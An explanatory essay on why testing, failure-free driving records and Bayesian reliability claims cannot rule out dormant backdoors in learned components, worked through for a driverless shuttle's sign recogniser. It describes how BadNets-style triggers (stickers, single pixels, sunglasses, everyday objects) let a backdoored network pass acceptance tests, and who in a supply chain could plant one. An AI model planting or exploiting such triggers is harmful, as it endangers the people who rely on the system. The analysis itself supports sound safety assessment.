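# Why testing and verification cannot rule out dormant backdoors in learned components

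## What a dormant backdoor in a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples are a neural network that detects traffic signs in a car's camera images and a language model that answers customers' letters. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a component and that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be as slight as a sticker, an odd phrase or one bright pixel. When the trigger is absent, the component behaves normally and the backdoor is dormant.

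*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. It calls the input that makes a dormant fault active an "activation pattern". Its classification includes faults that a developer plants to do harm later, such as logic bombs and trapdoors, and a backdoor in a neural network is a fault of this kind. A patient reviewer may find a logic bomb by reading the source code, but a network's backdoor is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There can be millions of weights, with no explanation of what each one does.

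### The BadNets stop sign

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, traces the first attack of this kind to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In that paper's scenario, a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network pays an outside trainer to do it. The customer keeps some test images hidden from the trainer and accepts the network only if its accuracy on those images reaches an agreed figure. The customer also fixes the network's architecture, so the trainer cannot attach a second network that looks for the trigger.

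A dishonest trainer must therefore deliver a network that reaches the agreed accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. The network must also give every input that contains the trigger a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give.

Gu and colleagues tried this first on handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is dark in the ordinary images, so the trigger would never appear by chance. Across 90 versions of the attack, each making the network misread one digit as another, the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly.

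They then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They wanted the network to read a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed limit sign.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
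| Accuracy, ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the yellow-square backdoor lost 0.7 points of average accuracy, the figure a customer would most likely check, and the one with the flower backdoor gained a little. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph illustrates that the effect can survive outside the computer, but it can't show how reliably.

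A sticker makes a sign harder for any network to classify, but a companion experiment suggests that the backdoor caused most of the errors. In that experiment, the backdoor was designed to produce any wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared. The network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of the stickered signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored network.

Summaries of the experiment tend to leave out the middle row of the table, which shows that accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 points, to 76.3%, with the bomb. Someone who could compare the backdoored network with an honest one would have seen that something was off. But the customer hired a trainer because they had no honest network, and 76.3% on one class, taken alone, just looks like the result of a mediocre recogniser. BadNets therefore established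 that a backdoored network can pass an ordinary acceptance test, but not that every possible test would have missed these particular backdoors. Results of that stronger kind came later and rely on cryptography.

Later attacks in the research literature were less crude. Vassilev and colleagues list face-recognition backdoors that respond to physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings, and others that are in the network's structure instead of its weights.

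### Rare accidents and adversarial examples

Every complex system has failures that hardly ever happen, and it is tempting to file a dormant backdoor among them. Whether that is right turns on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that a system meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula for a system that answers one demand at a time:

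probability of dangerous failure = Σ O(x) · P(x), summed over all inputs x

Here O(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on input x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is how likely x is under the operational profile. A fault therefore matters in proportion to how often inputs happen to trigger it during use.

Zhao's illustration comes from a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A sensible engineer therefore fixes the five-year fault first and may never fix the others.

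That reasoning holds when nobody is trying to trigger the fault. The conditions that set off a 5,000-year fault then arise by chance, about once every 5,000 years. If someone knows the conditions and brings them about once a week, the same fault produces 52 failures a year instead of the estimated 0.0002, an increase by a factor of 260,000. The attacker has changed P(x) in the formula, while O(x) and the software itself are the same as before.

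A backdoor is a fault planted so that someone can trigger it on purpose. The NIST glossary's definition requires the trigger to be rare in the normal operating environment, since otherwise it would spoil the component's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. The attacker therefore wants the natural trigger rate, which is how often the trigger appears when nobody is presenting it on purpose, to be as low as possible. A low natural rate is reassuring if the fault is accidental, but it is very little reassurance if the fault was planted, because the attacker can present the trigger deliberately.

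An adversarial example is also a deliberate attack, but on a model that nobody has tampered with. It is an input that an attacker has modified, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as exploiting bugs in the model, and they mention earlier work in which researchers designed stickers that made an untampered network misread a stop sign. Those researchers had to search for a pattern that fooled the network and use whatever they found. Someone planting a backdoor chooses the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be as unremarkable as a yellow square.

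*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from natural adversarial examples by who can exploit them. Anyone with enough skill can potentially find and exploit a natural adversarial example, but the paper's backdoors require a secret key, which only the dishonest trainer and the trainer's friends hold. Testers can search for adversarial examples with the same tools as an attacker and learn something about how hard they are to find. But searching for a backdoor without the key doesn't show them how easily someone with the key could use it.

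These distinctions concern where a weakness came from and who knows about it, which may not be visible in the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every stop sign in a training set from one town happened to have a yellow permit sticker, a network might learn to rely on the sticker without any attacker being involved.

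### Who can plant one

The opportunities follow the path of the model from raw data to the vehicle.

- A data contributor can add or alter training examples. Gu and colleagues planted their sign backdoors by this route, with extra images that carried both the trigger and a false label. The contributor need never meet the trainer, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.
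- A training provider controls the data and also the settings of the training run, down to the random numbers at its start.
- Someone who edits weights can change the finished model directly. The trainer can do this before delivery, and so can anybody who gets write access to the file afterwards.
- Someone who alters the training code or the deployment software can leave the data clean. The change may sit in a third-party library. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Michael Kim, one of the four researchers on the Goldwasser work, describes the plainest version: a separate piece of code, attached to the network, that takes over when the trigger appears.

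A developer who starts from a downloaded model adds that model's makers to the list. Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as a form of development, so on their view each update to a model opens the same routes again.

A backdoor attack involves planting the backdoor and later triggering it. Different people can carry out these two steps, years apart. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use, although control of the source code can replace control of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a firm that trains a loan classifier for a bank and later sells applicants, who had no part in building the model, a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

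### The shuttle and its safety claim

The operator of a driverless shuttle might build neither its cameras nor the software that recognises signs, pedestrians and other vehicles in their images. Instead, it might buy that software from a supplier as a finished model. Even an honest supplier may have bought the training images from one firm and rented computers from another. Long before neural networks were sold this way, Avižienis and colleagues pointed out that off-the-shelf components may contain faults that the buyer does not know about.

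Before the shuttle carries passengers, somebody has to judge its safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the term as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft rules did not prescribe a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley. If the shuttle's operator wants to claim a rate of failures per mile, it chooses the rate itself.

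How well an assessor can examine the recogniser depends on the contract. With black-box access, they can only feed it images and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also read its architecture and weights. Security writers, including Vassilev and colleagues, often use these terms for what an attacker knows. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the person looking for the backdoor can see, which is the sense relevant to a safety case.

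The claim to be judged is that the shuttle's rate of dangerous failures per mile stays below a given limit, even if someone can influence what its camera sees.

The second half of that sentence is the contentious part, and many engineers would leave it to security specialists. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) take the common position that security requires analysing a malicious actor, while reliability and safety can be studied in benign surroundings. This division of labour is workable, but it doesn't justify dropping the clause from the claim, because a pedestrian hit by the shuttle is equally hurt whether the sign was misread by accident or through someone's plan. Avižienis and colleagues had already conceded that, in their own field, considering only nonmalicious faults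 addressed only part of the problem.

Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction could also remove the stop sign, which would cause even a recogniser without a backdoor to fail. The safety case should deal with missing signs, but the backdoor adds a hazard that is harder to notice. A missing sign endangers every driver, and someone is likely to report it. Drivers can still read a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, and only the shuttle misreads it, so the altered sign can stay up for weeks.

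The claim can be written as a sum:

dangerous failures per mile = failures without any trigger + (natural trigger rate + attack rate) × chance that a trigger leads to danger

The attack rate is how often someone who knows the trigger presents it to the system in service. If someone puts a sticker on one stop sign on the loop, the shuttle meets the trigger once every five miles, so the attack rate is 0.2 per mile. If the recogniser misreads the sign nine times in ten (the BadNets figure) and one misreading in a hundred puts somebody in danger (an invented figure), the second term is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0018 per mile, or about one dangerous failure every 560 miles. The shuttle may have had a perfect record before the sticker went up.

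## What failure-free miles and test runs can show

The first evidence an assessor usually sees is a record of failure-free driving. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is and why it does so little to rule out a backdoor.

### The rule for failure-free miles

Suppose the shuttle has the same small chance p of a dangerous failure in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)^n. If testers drive n miles without a failure, they can ask which values of p would have made that result a surprising piece of luck. By convention they draw the line at a 5% chance:

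(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

At any p that satisfies this inequality, a clean run would happen at most one time in twenty. The testers therefore reject such values and claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is very nearly

n = 3 / p

The shuttle needs about three million failure-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most one per million miles. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6 million.

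Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% figure means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the vehicle is safe, which nobody can calculate without also stating prior beliefs about the vehicle.

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Putting p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the rule gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

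This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with some fatal crashes would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. Safety on more common events can be shown with far less driving, and 1.6 million failure-free miles are enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported crashes.

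The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate the highest failure rate consistent with a given number of failure-free miles. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with a rate as high as 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. The cars were probably much safer than that, but they had driven too few miles to show it.

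### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty decades earlier. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

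In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once every ten billion hours on average, so the expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. An estimate based on a single failure would be very imprecise, so a proper test would take even longer.

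They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six programs in an earlier experiment, they fitted a trend to the falling failure rates and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Inputs rarely trigger the bugs that remain, so each takes longer to find than the one before.

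Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion. Littlewood and Strigini think better statistics would not help much because there is too little evidence.

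The method does work well for modest targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has to act only when something goes wrong. To be 99% confident that such a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, engineers must see about 46,000 demands without a failure, and they ran a test of that size at Sizewell. The same arithmetic applies to test runs of the shuttle's recogniser on stored images, provided the images are a fair sample of what it will meet in service.

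### A trigger that seldom turns up

If the recogniser has a backdoor with a natural trigger rate of q per mile, the chance that n miles of testing include the trigger at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table gives this chance for the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation, and the distance needed to raise it to 95%. The last column is based on the same fleet of 100 vehicles.

| Natural trigger rate per mile | Chance of meeting the trigger in 275 million miles | Miles for a 95% chance | Time for 100 vehicles |
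|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | almost 100% | 3 million | 50 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 94% | 300 million | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 24% | 3 billion | 137 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7% | 30 billion | 1,370 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.03% | 3 trillion | 137,000 years |

Three trillion miles is roughly how far all Americans together drive in a year, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. A test long enough to show that a vehicle matches the human fatality rate would miss the rarest trigger in the table 9,997 times out of 10,000.

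Even these figures overstate what the test can detect, because the shuttle can meet a trigger without anyone noticing. If the natural trigger rate is 10⁻⁹, and the odds of misreading and danger are the same as for the stickered stop sign, 275 million miles have a 24% chance of including the trigger but only about a 0.25% chance of including a dangerous failure caused by the backdoor.

Testers who check every sign reading, and not just the dangerous outcomes, have a 22% chance of recording a misreading caused by the trigger. They would still have to distinguish it from an ordinary error. Even the network without a backdoor in the BadNets experiment misread one ordinary sign in ten, so a single misread stop sign with a bit of yellow paper on it might not attract much attention.

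### Everyday objects as triggers

The lowest possible natural trigger rate depends on what can serve as a trigger. Strange, custom-made patterns would almost never appear by accident, but they might look suspicious on a street. Experiments with ordinary objects suggest that an attacker has many other triggers to choose from.

Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven kinds of object on or near their faces, including sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers and a strip of white tape. They used the 3,205 pictures to plant backdoors in face-recognition networks. When pictures with a trigger and a false label made up a quarter of the training data, the main network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 98% of the time when the object was present, for six of the seven objects.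 In those six cases, its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 98% or higher.

Earrings were the exception, working as a trigger 69% of the time. Further tests suggested that their position was the cause, since the networks relied little on anything off the face. Sunglasses also worked less well when the researchers moved them to the edge of the picture. In a smaller experiment on object recognition, a yellow smiley sticker also triggered the backdoor more than 90% of the time.

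These researchers had to stage their photographs, whereas Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for triggers already present in two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They searched for objects that often appear alongside many others, such as jeans, wheels, chairs and doormats. They could then relabel existing pictures, for example by giving a false label to every picture of a guitar or a skateboard that also contained jeans.

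The trigger worked 68% of the time on average in networks trained on such sets from Open Images. These networks were 72% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 79% for networks without a backdoor. This attack was weaker than the staged one and reduced normal accuracy more.

Using a common object as the trigger gives an attacker plenty of existing training pictures, but it also risks exposing the backdoor. If the shuttle misread signs whenever someone in jeans stood beside them, testers would probably find out on the first morning. The 2022 study excluded triggers such as hands, eyes and people because they could activate the backdoor by accident.

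However, an attacker can avoid the trade-off. In the 2020 study, the team also trained networks on pictures with sunglasses or a bandana digitally pasted in, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted ones. So the trigger does not have to be common in existing photographs. Where the object appears also matters. Yellow sticky notes are common in offices but rare on stop signs.

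Neither study measured how often such objects appear per mile of road. An assessor could measure this for any given object but cannot tell which object to count without knowing the trigger.

### When someone chooses the input

In all the calculations so far, the trigger appears by chance, but an attacker can present it at will. The 95% limit holds only for the operational profile under which the testers drove. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, with no attacker involved. They write that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Zhao and colleagues likewise count a move to another country among the things that can change a driverless car's failure rate.

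If the profile changes harmlessly, an assessor may be able to adjust the limit and still use it. If no kind of mile is more than L times as likely in service as it was in testing, the failure rate in service is at most L times the rate in testing. Suppose the shuttle moves to a town where icy roads are ten times as common and no other condition is more than ten times as common. A limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile then becomes 1.09 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse but still useful.

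This correction fails for the sticker trigger. Suppose the trigger occurred naturally 10⁻¹² times per mile during testing, and the attack rate in service is 0.2 per mile, as in the earlier sticker example. L is then 200 billion, and the corrected limit is about 2,200 failures per mile, which is too high to rule anything out. To bring the limit back down to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the testers would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ failure-free miles, as far as everyone in the United States drives in 18 million years. If the trigger never occurs naturally, L is infinite and no amount of driving is enough.

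The actual failure rate in this example was 0.0018 per mile, about 165,000 times the limit that 275 million failure-free miles would support. This gap can arise even if the testers made no mistakes, because their record limited only the combined rate of failures without a trigger and failures from triggers that turn up naturally. It contained no information about the attack rate, which depends on what somebody decides to do after the test.

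Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair, because the repair may have introduced another fault. By the same reasoning, a retrained recogniser would have to start again from zero, and retraining is also another opportunity to plant a backdoor. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a company which observed a fatal failure during testing would have to redesign the vehicle, and the redesign could make the data obsolete.

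### Larger fleets and simulation

Kalra and Paddock were writing when Google had 55 test cars, and companies can now collect miles much faster. For ordinary failures, this is a good objection to their argument. At the pace assumed in the RAND calculation, 10,000 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days.

The same fleet would still need almost 1,400 years for a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that occurs naturally at a rate of 10⁻¹² per mile. However many miles it drove, its record would include a deliberate attack only if somebody happened to carry one out. If all 10,000 vehicles used the same recogniser, a person who knew the trigger could use it on any of them.

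Large fleets are more useful for noticing an attack that has already begun. In the sticker example, on average one misreading in a hundred endangers somebody. An operator who compared the camera's readings with a map of known stop signs could spot the problem after the first few misreadings. That is a good reason to monitor the shuttle in service, but monitoring can't support a claim made before release, and it is little protection against an attacker who waits until one misreading will be enough to cause harm.

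Simulation produces miles even faster. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, and more than 10 billion in simulation. Ten billion miles give only a 1% chance of meeting the one-in-a-trillion trigger, even if the simulator produces it as often as real streets do. The simulator may never produce the trigger, because simulated streets contain only what their designers allowed for, and the designers may not have allowed for a stop sign with a yellow square.

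Butler and Finelli had considered a version of this idea, which they called accelerated testing. They accepted that it could work for a slow system. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer takes in at least ten inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing, and someone must also check whether each answer is right. Simulation makes that check easier because the simulator already has the correct label for every sign it draws. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as a supplement to road tests, but they still expected some uncertainty to remain when the vehicles went on sale.

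Simulators are more promising when testers use them to depart from ordinary traffic. Testers can put a sticker on every stop sign, much as an attacker would, instead of waiting for one to appear. They could choose the stickers from a catalogue of scenarios or invent them. If they happened to try the yellow square, a few dozen signs would be enough to expose the BadNets backdoor.

The rule for failure-free miles also applies to stickered signs. If the recogniser correctly reads 3,000 stop signs with stickers drawn at random from a collection, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than one in a thousand signs with stickers drawn that way. If the collection has squares and circles but no flowers, the claim doesn't cover a backdoor that responds to a flower sticker.

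## Bayesian reliability claims when a planted fault is possible

The rule behind the 275 million miles does not use what an assessor may already know about the shuttle, such as its design, its simulator results or the supplier's record. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the driving record. The result is a direct statement about the failure rate, for example that it is below the limit with 95% probability.

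The weak point of a Bayesian reliability claim is the prior. Few assessors could say how probable they find every failure rate between zero and one, so statisticians often use a mathematically convenient distribution instead. When the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which distribution they chose. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives an example of a prior that only looks cautious. The assessor assumes that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability, so that on average it fails half the time. A system that bad would fail almost at once, so a few successes seem to rule out most of the faulty systems, and the assessor becomes confident much too quickly.

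### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for beliefs they can defend. Zhao and colleagues apply it to driverless cars, using two statements about the unknown rate X of fatal accidents per mile:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the rate the developers are trying to achieve, and θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that they have achieved it. The small number p_l is the lowest rate any vehicle could achieve, since a tyre can burst even on a perfectly programmed car. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after accounting for the driving record.

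Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior has only two points. If there have been no deaths, it puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to claim. A vehicle that met its goal can be no worse than ε. Among vehicles that break the limit, the one that breaks it by a hair is the hardest to expose by driving. Bayes' rule then gives:

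confidence in the limit p after n clean miles = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In their example, the limit p is the human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they meet the limit. The RAND fleet of 100 cars would cover that distance in about three years. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, which would take the same fleet nearly 22 years.

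The saving depends on how well the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from the history of similar systems and from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such subsystems help less if the camera recogniser is the only part of the shuttle that reads stop signs, because a brake that reacts to obstacles won't stop the shuttle at an empty junction.

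The formula holds only when p is above ε, the engineering goal. For any limit below ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero however far the cars drive. The assessor said only that the rate is probably no higher than ε, so the prior may give zero probability to every rate below ε, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. To claim a rate below ε, the assessor needs some other reason to believe in it.

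### Adding a backdoor to the prior

If the prior gives a backdoor zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero, whatever the driving record. The two-point prior gives it zero probability because it assumes that X is the same in testing and in service.

This original illustration uses invented starting probabilities and treats the backdoor as a separate hypothesis. The assessor thinks the shuttle is 90% likely to be good, with 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per mile, and 9% likely to be poor, with 10⁻⁷. The remaining 1% is the probability that the shuttle's recogniser has a backdoor whose trigger never occurs naturally, but that the shuttle is otherwise as reliable as the good one. The shuttle then drives 69 million miles without a dangerous failure.

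| | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Poor | 9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Backdoored | 1% | 99.3% | 1.1% |

The last column is the product of the previous two, divided by the sum of the products. After the driving, the probability that the shuttle is poor is almost zero. The probability that it is backdoored has risen slightly, because it gained a share of what the poor shuttle lost. The odds of good against backdoored are still 90 to 1, since both were equally likely to produce this record. More driving would not change those odds, and the probability of a backdoor would stay at about 1.1%.

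For accidental failures, the record is real evidence. The average rate across the three possibilities, leaving out attacks, has fallen from 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. What remains is the risk from a deliberate attack:

remaining risk = 0.011 × attack rate × chance that a trigger leads to danger

With one stickered stop sign on the shuttle's five-mile loop, the expected rate of dangerous failures through a backdoor is 0.011 × 0.2 × 0.009, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per mile. This figure averages over a 98.9% chance that the sticker triggers no backdoor and a 1.1% chance that it triggers one and causes a dangerous failure about every 560 miles.

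With the 1.1% unchanged, this term would fall below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ only if the shuttle encountered the trigger less than once in about 9,000 miles. If the sticker stayed up permanently, the probability of a backdoor would have to be below about six in a million. Scans of the model or records of how the supplier trained it might lower that probability, but failure-free driving can't lower it.

The attack rate has to come from threat analysis. An analyst would ask who could know the trigger, what they would gain by using it, how easily they could reach the route and how long an altered sign would stay up. The number of past attacks on shuttles is a poor guide, because the formula uses the attack rate for a shuttle that has a backdoor, and whoever planted the backdoor probably intended to use it.

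The wording of the claim matters too. Suppose the operator claims 95% confidence that the rate in service, attacks included, is below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The shuttle passes, because it is 98.9% likely to be good. Yet with the sticker in place, the average rate is over 1,800 times the limit. A claim at 99% confidence would fail, and no amount of driving would change that. Zhao and colleagues, who did not have backdoors in mind, warn that a prior that is cautious for one measure can be optimistic for another. A safety case should therefore give the average rate as well as the confidence.

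Even when no attacker is involved, a long run of successful tests can reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the usual assumption that each run is independent of the last. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, successes first raise confidence in the claim and then lower it. An extremely long run of successes begins to suggest a cause other than reliability, perhaps that the tests were unrepresentatively easy. Tests of a backdoored recogniser are easy in this way whenever the road doesn't contain the trigger.

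### Claims that software is probably fault-free

A claim that a component is probably fault-free seems better suited to cases where there may be an attacker, because if the component has no faults, it doesn't matter how often anyone presents a particular input. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that the probability that a system is fault-free is a lower bound on the probability that it survives any length of service. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, engineers could show either that it fails on at most one in 100,000 or that it is 90% likely to be fault-free. The second claim would still hold if the mix of demands changed, as long as the range of possible demands stayed the same.

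Clean operation can then push the prediction above this minimum. Take a system in a fleet of cars that is 50% likely to be fault-free and has run for a year without failing. Let y be the chance that a faulty version survives a year. The chance of surviving a second year is

(1 + y²) / (1 + y)

A very bad system, with y near 0, would probably have failed in the first year, and a system with y near 1 would probably survive the second. The chance of a second clean year is lowest in between, at y ≈ 0.41, where it is still 83%.

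This reasoning assumes that a faulty system has the same y in both years. A backdoored recogniser can be certain to survive the first year, when nobody presents the trigger, and certain to fail in the second, when somebody does. The same calculation then gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. The clean year has not raised the original probability that the system is fault-free.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, show that the evidence a passed test provides depends on testability, the probability that a program fails a test if it is faulty. Suppose a program is 50% likely to be correct and, if faulty, would fail one test in a thousand. After it passes 3,000 tests, it is 95% likely to be correct. If its testability were zero, that probability would still be 50%. Replacing typical inputs with ones that are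 better at revealing faults helps against a backdoor only if the new inputs sometimes include the trigger.

The initial probability must therefore come from somewhere other than testing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the kind of software for which a claim of having no faults is believable. One example is Sizewell B, which has two protection systems. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults.

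For a channel this simple, Littlewood and Rushby would want a formal specification of what it must do and a proof that the software does it. Even then, they consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. They add a separate term for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, and suggest 10⁻⁵ for it. Better testing of either channel doesn't reduce that term, just as better testing doesn't reduce the backdoor term in the shuttle's total risk.

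A camera recogniser is very different from the Sizewell backup. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect driverless-car software to be fault-free. It is more reasonable to claim only that the recogniser is probably free of planted faults. This narrower claim would still be valuable because it would hold at any attack rate.

But the usual support for such a claim is weak when a fault may have been planted. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest arguing either that the developer's earlier products, made in the same way, turned out to be fault-free, or that the checks are known to catch nearly all faults. Since nobody can be certain a past product had no faults, they propose treating one with a long clean history as having a failure rate close to zero. This works for accidental faults, but a dormant backdoor could have been in all the earlier products without causing failures, and a supplier with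 an honest past may have since hired a dishonest engineer.

The operating environment assumed in the claim also has to include everything an attacker could put in front of the camera. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing "in a specific operating environment". If that environment is the shuttle's loop as it looked during testing, the claim does not cover the same loop with a sticker added.

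Even without attackers, inferring a probability of fault-freeness from good development practice needs more evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that data on how well development methods work is not widely available. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory used to predict failure-free operation from confidence in fault-freeness.

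### What a model update costs

Suppose version A of the vehicle has completed its 69 million miles and the supplier delivers version B. Zhao and colleagues use what the assessor learned from A, while accounting for the change, by quantifying how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed with B | Time for 100 vehicles |
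|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | 10 months |
| 80% | about 170 million | 8 years |

At 99% confidence, version B thus needs more than a quarter as many miles as A did. At 80% confidence, it needs more than twice as many, even though the assessor has more evidence than before. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that A met the engineering goal, but for B has only the weaker belief that it is at least as good as A.

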